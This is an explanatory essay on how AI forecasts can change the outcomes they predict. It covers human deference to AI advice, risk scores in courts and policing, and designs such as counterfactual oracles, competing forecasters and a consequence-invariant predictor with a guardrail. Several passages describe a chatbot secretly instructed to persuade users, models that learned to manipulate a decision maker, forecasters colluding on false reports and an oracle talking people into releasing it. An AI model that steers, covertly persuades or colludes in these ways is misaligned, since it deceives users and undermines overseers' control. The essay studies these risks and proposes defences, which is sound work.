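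In the strategy game, the researchers told the models about a later event and asked them to update their forecasts. When the news mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten. But the changes were often too large or too small, and on average they made the forecasts no more accurate. In an earlier pilot from *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), telling Claude Opus 4.5 about a real intervention in the game made its forecasts much worse.

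Knowing the direction of an effect is enough to choose between two answers that differ only in how well they keep the peace, but not when one of them involves a harm such as evicting several villages.

The epidemic model included an intervention, the vaccination of part of a population of 5,000. All 23 AI models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Excluding unavoidable error due to chance, their average error was 153 people for forecasts to day 40 of the epidemic and 191 for forecasts to day 60. Most models also forecast the epidemic without vaccination less accurately than a standard set of equations that used the same report.

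The models did worse on rare events, which they overestimated. In the city game, they gave events with an average chance of 1.5 per cent average forecasts of 5 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. An oversight system with this fault would raise many false alarms about coups. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the best available systems would probably do better.

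### The storm does not read the forecast

Hurricane forecasting shows that predictions can become more accurate without giving anyone power over the storm's path. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

If a town receives a storm forecast on Tuesday rather than Wednesday, more people may evacuate in time. To steer the evacuation, a system would have to predict how many families would drive inland after a forecast of 60 per cent rather than 40, and better knowledge of wind and water would not help with that. With a truce, the people who read the forecast also decide whether the fighting resumes, so the system would have to account for their reaction to the forecast to predict the outcome at all.

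### Why intelligence does not bring omniscience

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the state of everything in the universe and could calculate the whole future. If the world works like this, a superintelligent AI might foresee almost anything. The usual objection comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially, and because no measurement is perfect, the system can be unpredictable even if it follows exact laws.

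Suppose the error in a storm's predicted position doubles every day, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 1,000 kilometres.

| Error in the first measurement | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 10 |
| 1 metre | 20 |
| 1 millimetre | 30 |

If a forecast's error doubles every day, it grows 1,024-fold in ten days, so a measurement a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days. Another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement. Greater intelligence helps to design better instruments, but it can't change how fast the error grows. After about ten days, real weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the place and season.

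Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how unpredictable this makes people. If some human choices depend on tiny differences in the brain, even a superintelligence could not predict them reliably, and manipulating people over long periods would be harder. This would count against the claim that an AI could bring about any chosen outcome.

A system that cannot predict individual events may still be able to influence the odds. No one can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but July will reliably be warmer there than January. Similarly, a system might be unable to predict which truces will collapse but still predict correctly that a certain kind of forecast leads to fewer collapses overall.

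### Correcting instead of predicting

A stronger reply to the argument from chaos is that control often needs little foresight. A pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but a good player keeps it in parts of the table where the next shot is manageable.

If a boat's distance from its course doubles every day, its crew can still stay within 2 kilometres of the course indefinitely by measuring the distance to within a kilometre and steering back once a day. Each correction leaves an error of up to 1 kilometre, which grows to at most 2 by the next day. If the crew could make only one correction, staying that close for 30 days would require measuring their position to within about two thousandths of a millimetre.

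An oversight system that reports every month needs to know only which answer would help that month, because it can see what happened before it answers again. Suppose the right answer lowers tension between two armies by one step and the wrong one raises it by one step. A system that picks the right answer six times in ten has about a two-thirds chance of having lowered the tension after a year, and about a 93 per cent chance after five years. A small advantage that would be nearly worthless in a single forecast can therefore give the system fairly reliable control over many forecasts.

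This depends on the effects lasting from month to month. If the armies forget each forecast by the time the next one appears, five years of forecasting achieve no more than one month. The system must also correctly predict the direction in which its forecasts shift events. If it mistakes an association for an effect, it may shift them the wrong way every month.

Other people can make corrections too. The office publishes one forecast a month, but a faction that wants war can shell a village on any night, so it may undo the effect of each forecast before the next one comes out. The system could respond by reporting daily, if the office let it. But if a commander stopped reading the reports, the system could make no more corrections and would have to rely on how far ahead it could predict him.

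## How far do people and institutions follow forecasts?

Many people follow what an AI tells them, though an AI can't influence a commander who has stopped reading its reports. The evidence comes mostly from online experiments, courtrooms, police departments, schools and markets. It shows that forecasts and advice change anywhere from almost none to a large share of people's decisions. The size of the effect depends largely on whether people trust the source, whether they have another one, and whether anyone acts on what they learn.

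### Believing that an AI has predicted you

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* describes four experiments, with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the main version, people played for real money and could take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The participants knew that their choice could no longer change the contents.

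Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the dollar when they thought an AI had set the contents, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up in the AI groups and 15 per cent in the random groups. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high in the AI groups as in the random groups.

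About 43 per cent of people in the AI groups gave up a guaranteed dollar by taking only Box B instead of both boxes. This reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent, depending on what the AI predicted. The lower figure applies if the AI always predicts that people will take only Box B. The box is then full, so taking both pays $4 and giving up the dollar costs a quarter of that. The higher figure applies if the AI always predicts that people will take both, because Box B is then empty and the dollar is all they can win. Both figures assume that everyone would otherwise have taken both boxes. But about 18 per cent of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar, so the AI accounts for only a little more than half of the loss.

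Some people may have treated their own choice as a clue to what the AI had predicted. That reasoning favours taking Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. At that rate, Box B alone has an expected value of $1.86, compared with $2.14 for both boxes. People who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it, so belief in its accuracy is not enough to explain their choice.

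The third study used everyday stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and has made the offer only if it predicted that you would not interview elsewhere. You must now decide whether to accept an interview with another company. Across three such stories, 10.6 per cent of answers gave up the extra opportunity when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. People's readiness to go along with a prediction is therefore not specific to AI, and it was greater when the prediction came from a human expert.

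In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the results. The AI always predicted that half of them would take both boxes and that the other half would take only Box B. These predictions never changed, but the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because more people began to take both boxes when it predicted that they would. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning.

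The "AI" in these experiments made no real predictions, and only a few dollars were at stake. Participants also had to choose before they learned what it had supposedly predicted. The results show that many people will treat an AI as an authority on their own behaviour without any evidence that it is one. They are weaker evidence of how a commander would respond to a published numerical forecast.

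### Open argument and hidden argument

An oracle that explains its forecast gives people an argument as well as a number. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who argue well or argue for a living. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

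| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two studies | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

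The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. If an office asks its AI to justify a warning, a long justification may therefore convince officials whether or not it is accurate.

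The AI also changed how much people donated. Participants in a separate study could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Fading would matter for a campaign that wants votes next year, but less for a decision that may come within an hour of the conversation, such as an order to move artillery.

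Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's minds. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

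The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did show a small effect from the hidden argument, about a tenth of the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. 40 per cent of the group never encountered its argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. After adjusting for the people it never reached, the argument's estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's, perhaps because the hidden arguments were so short. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it.

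The first of these reasons offers little reassurance about oversight, because officials raise the relevant subject every time they consult a forecasting system. A system with an interest in the truce would therefore have regular chances to discuss it. An official would probably also know more about the subject than a typical participant knew about basic income, and have colleagues to ask.

Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could find it by comparing its answers to the same questions over time. Slanted text leaves out facts or relies on certain words. Detecting a slant would be harder with a bare forecast, because a figure of 10 per cent looks the same whether or not it is the system's best estimate.

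### Trusting an adviser and following it

People can also follow an AI that is not trying to persuade them. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's decision as their own without noticing. Shaw gave figures from the research in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers, and in the first study they did so on more than half of the questions. Once they had opened the chat, they followed its advice over 90 per cent of the time when it was right and about 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

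People without a chatbot answered about 46 per cent of questions correctly. Those with one got 71 per cent right when its advice was correct and 31 per cent when it was wrong, and having it made them more confident in both cases. Their own judgement made a difference of only about ten points, which is close to pure deference. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

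*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Seventy-five per cent of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice, though some may have been planning to do what it suggested anyway. The trial found no improvement in their well-being.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a real decision. People were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking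 to a person and £30.40 without advice, and chance could explain the differences.

The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. It endorsed their plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it advised participants, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. An adviser that adapts to its users can earn their trust without changing their decisions.

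The AI in the Save the Children study had instructions to raise money, and donations rose. The comparison is loose because the sums and charities differed, but it suggests that an adviser's aim can matter more than how highly people rate the adviser. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much. An office that wants to know how far its staff defer to an AI should therefore look at their decisions rather than rely on asking whether they trust it.

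Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their values. An example of the last is a user who repeatedly asks what to write to a partner and sends Claude's words unchanged.

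Severe potential for this third kind of harm appeared in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message, appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 18,000 cases. The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

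The users asked "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer. They rated potentially harmful conversations higher than average, but gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships, at around 8 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for legal and government matters and close to zero for software.

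These low rates do not show that deference is rare, because Sharma and colleagues counted only cases that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Their figures would leave out a person who always follows good advice. They would also leave out an official who signs everything a reliable system recommends, even though that official may have lost real authority over the decision.

### What judges do with risk scores

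Unlike chatbot users, judges have a case file, long experience and personal responsibility for the result. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Roughly nine in ten defendants would have gone free before trial without a money bond if judges had followed the recommendations that came with the scores, but only about three in ten did.

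Kentucky's law changed how judges set bail, but they gradually returned to their old habits. The number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new offences rose too. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same score.

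Virginia gave judges risk scores for use in sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had high scores. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

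A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions in cases with and without a risk assessment. In preliminary results, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessments made little difference overall.

People who override a forecast keep control of the decision but do not necessarily improve it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked.

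Mistaken overrides complicate the case for human checks on oversight systems. A judge who overrides a score for no good reason limits the system's influence as much as one who has information the system lacks. If officials learn that most overrides are mistakes, they will have a reason to stop overriding, and the few whose overrides were useful might stop too. Requiring officials to record the information behind each override would help distinguish useful overrides from mistaken ones.

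### Police patrols and school warnings

Although judges can reduce a forecast's effect, police can unintentionally make one seem more accurate, as when a captain's extra patrols made random predictions appear correct. Software that learns from police records makes this problem worse because patrols produce the data it uses for later predictions.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but last year's records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records an offence on one day in four. After a year the totals are about 102 and 10. These totals appear to be strong evidence for the software's choice, but the gap grew only because the software sent every patrol to the same district.

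In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed software that sets each district's chance of a patrol equal to its share of recorded crime. If the records include only what patrols find, a district with slightly more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken this effect but do not always remove it. Giving less weight to offences found in places that police visit often works better.

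For *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Police following its predictions would have gone mainly to areas where they already made many drug arrests, although survey data suggested drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to be targeted.

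This was a simulation, but a field experiment in Los Angeles was more reassuring. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. That doesn't show the arrests were fair, since the analysts used police records too.

Forecasts can also have effects their makers did not intend. In 2013, Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, and gave it to local commanders. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list was meant to help prevent violence, but officers may have used it to look for suspects.

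Wisconsin's school early-warning system shows that an accurate forecast can have little effect. The system estimates how likely children aged about 11 to 14 are to finish high school on time, and labels those below a threshold as high-risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of data and found that the system ranked students accurately by risk.

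Researchers estimated the effect of the system's high-risk label by comparing students just on either side of the threshold, who were almost identical except that only some had the label. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

They also argued that schools could target help just as efficiently without individual forecasts, by using information about a student's school and district. Much of the risk came from those surroundings. A school can use a warning to identify pupils who need help, but the warning does not provide tutors or more money for a poor district. Similarly, a truce office could correctly identify every village in danger and still have no observers to send.

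### Measuring how far an operator can move people

The examples so far measure influence in dollars, opinions, prison sentences and arrests. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure. Performative power is how far the operator of a predictive system can change people's behaviour by changing what the system does:

P = sup_f (1/n) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

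Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what that person would do if the operator changed the system to f. "dist" measures how different the two are, and E averages over chance. The formula averages this expected difference over all n people, and "sup" takes the largest average that any available change could produce.

Suppose ten commanders read the truce office's forecasts. If the office announced 85 per cent instead of 15, six of them would each move ten guns forward and the other four would do nothing, an average change of six guns per commander. If nothing else the office could publish would have a larger average effect, the office's performative power over gun positions is six.

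The measure ignores direction. If a different announcement made five commanders each move ten guns forward and the other five each move ten back, the average change would be ten, even though the total number of guns at the front stayed the same. The measure also shows how much influence is available to the operator regardless of what the operator wants, so an office may have great performative power and never use it.

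Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power can predict almost as accurately by learning from existing data alone as by also trying to change people's behaviour. A forecasting system would therefore gain little accuracy by trying to manipulate readers who ignore its forecasts.

In one model of a firm's power to change behavior through its predictions, people change details about themselves to get a better prediction. Suppose only one bank offers a loan that is worth $500 to an applicant. The applicant will accept up to $500 worth of trouble to satisfy the bank's scoring system, for example by closing accounts or moving savings. The bank has the most power if it can set separate requirements for each applicant, because it can then demand as much from each one as that person will accept.

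An applicant who faces a burdensome requirement at one bank can go to another that offers an identical loan. In the model, competition between two such firms can reduce performative power to zero, much as two shops selling identical goods can undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Other alternatives, such as borrowing from a relative, also reduce performative power.

People can leave a bank, but those under oversight rarely have a similar choice. They usually can't choose which system their government uses to watch them, and an AI agent can't choose its guardrail. The officials who read the forecasts have more protection if they can buy them from several suppliers, but they would lose it if they relied on a single company's system.

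A choice of suppliers helps only if people use it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera*, measured the performative power of search engines. Volunteers installed a browser extension that quietly rearranged some of their search results, and the researchers compared tens of thousands of clicks. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by roughly 40 per cent. The volunteers could have scrolled further or opened another search engine in seconds, but the order of the results still determined much of what they read. A system that orders the items in a commander's morning briefing might similarly affect what the commander reads, even if it left the text of each item unchanged.

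### Trusted forecasters in markets

Investors have good reason to check forecasts, because their own money is at stake, but they also follow forecasters they trust. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers Warren Buffett, whose company, Berkshire Hathaway, outperformed the stock market for decades. Suppose Buffett buys shares at $30 and his purchase pushes the price to $33. Others may still be right to buy at $33, because he chose this company over many others and probably expects the price to rise further. Their purchases push the price higher, so his forecast begins to come true partly because he made it.

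If Buffett was wrong about the company, its profits will eventually disappoint investors and the price will fall, because his forecast influences the price for a while but not the company's underlying earnings.

A trusted forecast can also turn out wrong because people follow it. Suppose Buffett thinks private equity (funds that invest in companies whose shares do not trade publicly) is overpriced, so he avoids it. Investors follow him and withdraw their money. The funds, with less to invest, keep only their best prospects, so their average return rises. Buffett now appears to have been wrong, and investors may trust him less, although his judgement was sound when he made it. Levmore expects that if this happens often enough, investors will learn the pattern and it should disappear. The argument is theoretical, and he doubts that anyone could test it well, because many other things affect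 the returns.

If this argument is right, a forecaster's influence can damage its reputation, which it needs to stay influential. The truce office had this problem when peacekeepers acted on its warning, and an oversight system that people heed would have it too.

Markets have some protection against a mistaken forecast by an investor like Warren Buffett. Company earnings do not depend on what he thinks, and anyone who sees that he is wrong can profit by selling before the price falls. Levmore contrasts this with a politician whose warning about a hostile neighbour sets off an arms race, like the one Merton described. An arms race has no equivalent of an earnings report to show that the forecast was wrong.

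## Can a forecasting system be built that does not steer?

An earnings report can expose mistakes in an earnings forecast, but nothing comparable exists for a forecast of war. Some researchers have therefore tried to design forecasting systems that have no reason to choose an answer for the effect it would have. The four designs below try to take the choice of answer away from the forecaster, though the choice then tends to pass to someone else. None of them tries to stop forecasts from influencing people, since a forecast that changed nothing would be useless.

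Training a system to predict is not enough to keep it from steering. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that "just predicting" assumes the system makes each prediction as well as it can and never shapes early predictions to make later ones easier.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle". Suppose the truce office asks it every month how likely the truce is to collapse within ninety days. The oracle answers, and then a random draw determines what happens to the answer. In most months the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero and the office reads the answer. In about one month in twenty, the office erases the answer unread. A program then waits ninety days, records whether the truce held, and scores the answer. The reward is

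R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the office erased the answer and 0 if it didn't, F is what happened, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer cannot affect the truce. It therefore does best by giving the chance that the truce collapses if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle answers before the draw, so the office gets the same number in the months when it reads the answer.

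*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows with a diagram that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because the reward no longer depends on the world that the answer affects.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure, because investors and customers reacted. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on the ones people read.

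The remaining error follows from the formula. For a company that would earn 6 with no published forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment confirms that this kind of training produces the forecast that would be correct if nobody read it. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system capable of manipulation, because a network this simple cannot plan.

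Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an oracle's answer describes the wrong situation if it assumes that nobody will read it. The people asking know that they will read the answer, so the assumption is false by the time they use the answer.

How much this matters depends on how people react to the forecast. Suppose the nervous armies' truce has a 30 per cent chance of collapse if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle's forecast is 30 per cent and the risk after publication is 27, so the error is small. The error is larger with the peacekeepers, who send more observers when the forecast is higher. If the risk without a forecast is 80 per cent, the oracle's forecast is 80, and the peacekeepers' response cuts the risk to 32. But they still learned what they needed to know, which was the risk if they did nothing. Heitzig's objection is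 therefore strong if the office wants to know what will happen, but much weaker if it wants a warning.

The design also has practical limits. The program that scores erased answers must resist manipulation, and the question must be precise enough for a program to settle. An oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. The office must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's prediction might then account for people reading the second one's answer.

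Erasing answers also has drawbacks. An office that makes one forecast a month and erases one in twenty gets a scored answer less than once a year, and each erasure leaves the peacekeepers without a forecast in a month when they may need one.

For a given question and body of evidence, the oracle has only one best answer. But the operator still writes the questions, sets the rate of erasure and decides which records the scoring program relies on. An operator who knows how the armies react could ask only about the districts where the best answer will alarm them.

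Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no", so that it cannot talk anyone into releasing it. But people read each answer before it is scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are ones where it can make an unlikely result likely just by naming it. Whether the nervous armies' truce will collapse would be such a question.

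### Setting forecasters against each other

The counterfactual oracle cannot predict what would happen if the office acted on its answer, so the office needs conditional forecasts to learn this. But Othman and Sandholm showed that a single forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the office toward whichever option is easiest to predict. Hudson removes this gain by having two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores always add up to zero.

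In the earlier example, a prisoner exchange has a 50 per cent chance of extending the truce and joint patrols have a 25 per cent chance. Suppose forecasters A and B each forecast both options, and the office proposes the option with the highest single forecast. The table shows what A can expect under the logarithmic rule if B is honest.

| What A reports | What the office proposes | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's final score |
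|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Exchange | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20% for the exchange | Exchange, because B reports 50% | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 60% for the patrols | Patrols | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

In the last row, A moves the office to the more predictable option. But B also gets the easier question, so A gains no advantage and is left with the penalty for its false forecast.

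If both forecasters gave the exchange only a 20 per cent chance, the office would propose the patrols and both would score zero, as they would if both were honest. But either could then gain 0.223 by reporting honestly on the exchange, so they would not both keep lying.

Hudson proves this in general. With at least two forecasters and this way of choosing, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, so none can gain by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, the office takes the option it would have taken had it known the truth. Forecasters lose by misreporting the option the office takes, but for the other options the theorem guarantees only that they gain nothing by lying. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the forecasts are guaranteed to be "observationally" correct but not "counterfactually" correct. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can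 do this, so developers who want these incentives will have to build them deliberately.

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and treats the others' reports as fixed. If two forecasters could commit to the same false report, this scoring would not penalize them, because each would still score zero. Their scores would not improve either, so they would need some other motive to lie, such as a habit both learned in training or a motive instilled by a supplier that built them both.

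Cooperation between forecasters can sometimes help the office, for example when it averages the forecasts instead of taking the highest. With three or more forecasters, they might all understate the best option, and no single one could raise the average enough to correct the error. Several acting together could, and they would profit from doing so.

Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision maker favoured the actions forecast to have the best outcomes, and the training deliberately let the forecasting model improve its score by influencing that choice. Without competition, the model became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and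 results both kept rising.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that only took away the reward for influence. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy model. The competitors in both experiments were also versions of a single network, so the results show little about how competitors with different information would behave.

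The office must also describe its options in enough detail to keep the forecaster from influencing whatever is left open. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, which lets the forecaster influence what the diner orders. "Joint patrols" similarly leaves open the number and location of the patrols. More detail means many more options, but Hudson shows that the office can find the best one by repeatedly dividing the list in half and comparing the halves, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 plans.

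The office's preferences then determine what happens, and it can only express preferences about things it can measure. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a planner that picks the action predicted to produce the largest number of happy people. If the predictor actually forecasts what cameras will show, the planner may produce people who only look happy on camera. If the truce office prefers plans with few reported violations, even honest forecasters may lead it to a plan under which observers cannot report any.

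Competition could also make the office better at steering the commanders. Publishing a forecast is itself an action, so the office could ask forecasters what would follow from each number it might announce. Honest forecasters would report that announcing 15 per cent would lead to a 15 per cent risk and announcing 0 per cent would lead to a 10 per cent risk. The office would then know that a false announcement would save five more truces in every hundred than a true one.

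### Keeping effects out of training

Bengio and colleagues aim to build a predictor that has never been rewarded for the effects of its answers. Their Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of records. It is trained to estimate the "Bayesian posterior", the probability that an answer is correct given those records and some broad starting assumptions about how the world works.

The records distinguish facts from statements. If a general promises not to move first, the fact recorded is that he said so on a certain date, and the predictor must estimate separately whether he meant it. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the usual way of training language models, which rewards a model for continuing human text and may lead it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

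They call the training "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers therefore can't save several versions and keep the one whose published forecasts turned out best. They must still train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version of this property with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The number could equally be the position of a front line that moves a kilometre east or west each month. Suppose that forecasting any chance of an eastward move between 25 and 75 per cent makes that the actual chance, so many forecasts are self-consistent. A predictor could choose among them to drive the front to a town ten kilometres east of its starting point and hold it there. Consequence-invariance rules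 that out here, because any pull towards the town must come with an equal pull towards its mirror image, ten kilometres west of the start. But the predictor could still keep drawing the front back to the start, which is its own mirror image.

Feedback could still occur outside a single training run in two ways. Developers may add the results of published forecasts to the training data for the next version, and customers may switch to whichever system has the best track record.

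Some honest answers could still do damage, so a guardrail checks each one before release. It compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system gives the answer with the chance if it doesn't. The odds of harm are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the answer would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the system withholds it. An α of 0.69 would block any answer that doubled the odds of harm, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from a one-in-three chance to a one-in-two chance.

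In the example of the nervous armies, suppose the harm is the collapse of the truce, the risk is 30 per cent if the system issues no forecast, and α is 0.5. A forecast of 50 per cent would raise the log-odds of collapse by 0.85, and one of 85 per cent would raise them by about 2.6. Both increases exceed α, so the guardrail would block both forecasts. It would allow a forecast of 15 per cent, which would lower the log-odds.

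This works only if silence is the safe choice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In oversight it often isn't, because silence may mean no warning of an attack. Small effects could also add up. If twelve monthly forecasts each raised the log-odds of war by 0.4, which is under the threshold, and the effects simply accumulated, the risk would rise from 1 per cent to 55 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total effect of all the system's answers, and call a predictor dangerous if its answers exceed that limit even with the guardrail in place.

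Their main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of R_shell and C_bad group all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the predictor's settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If no band had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

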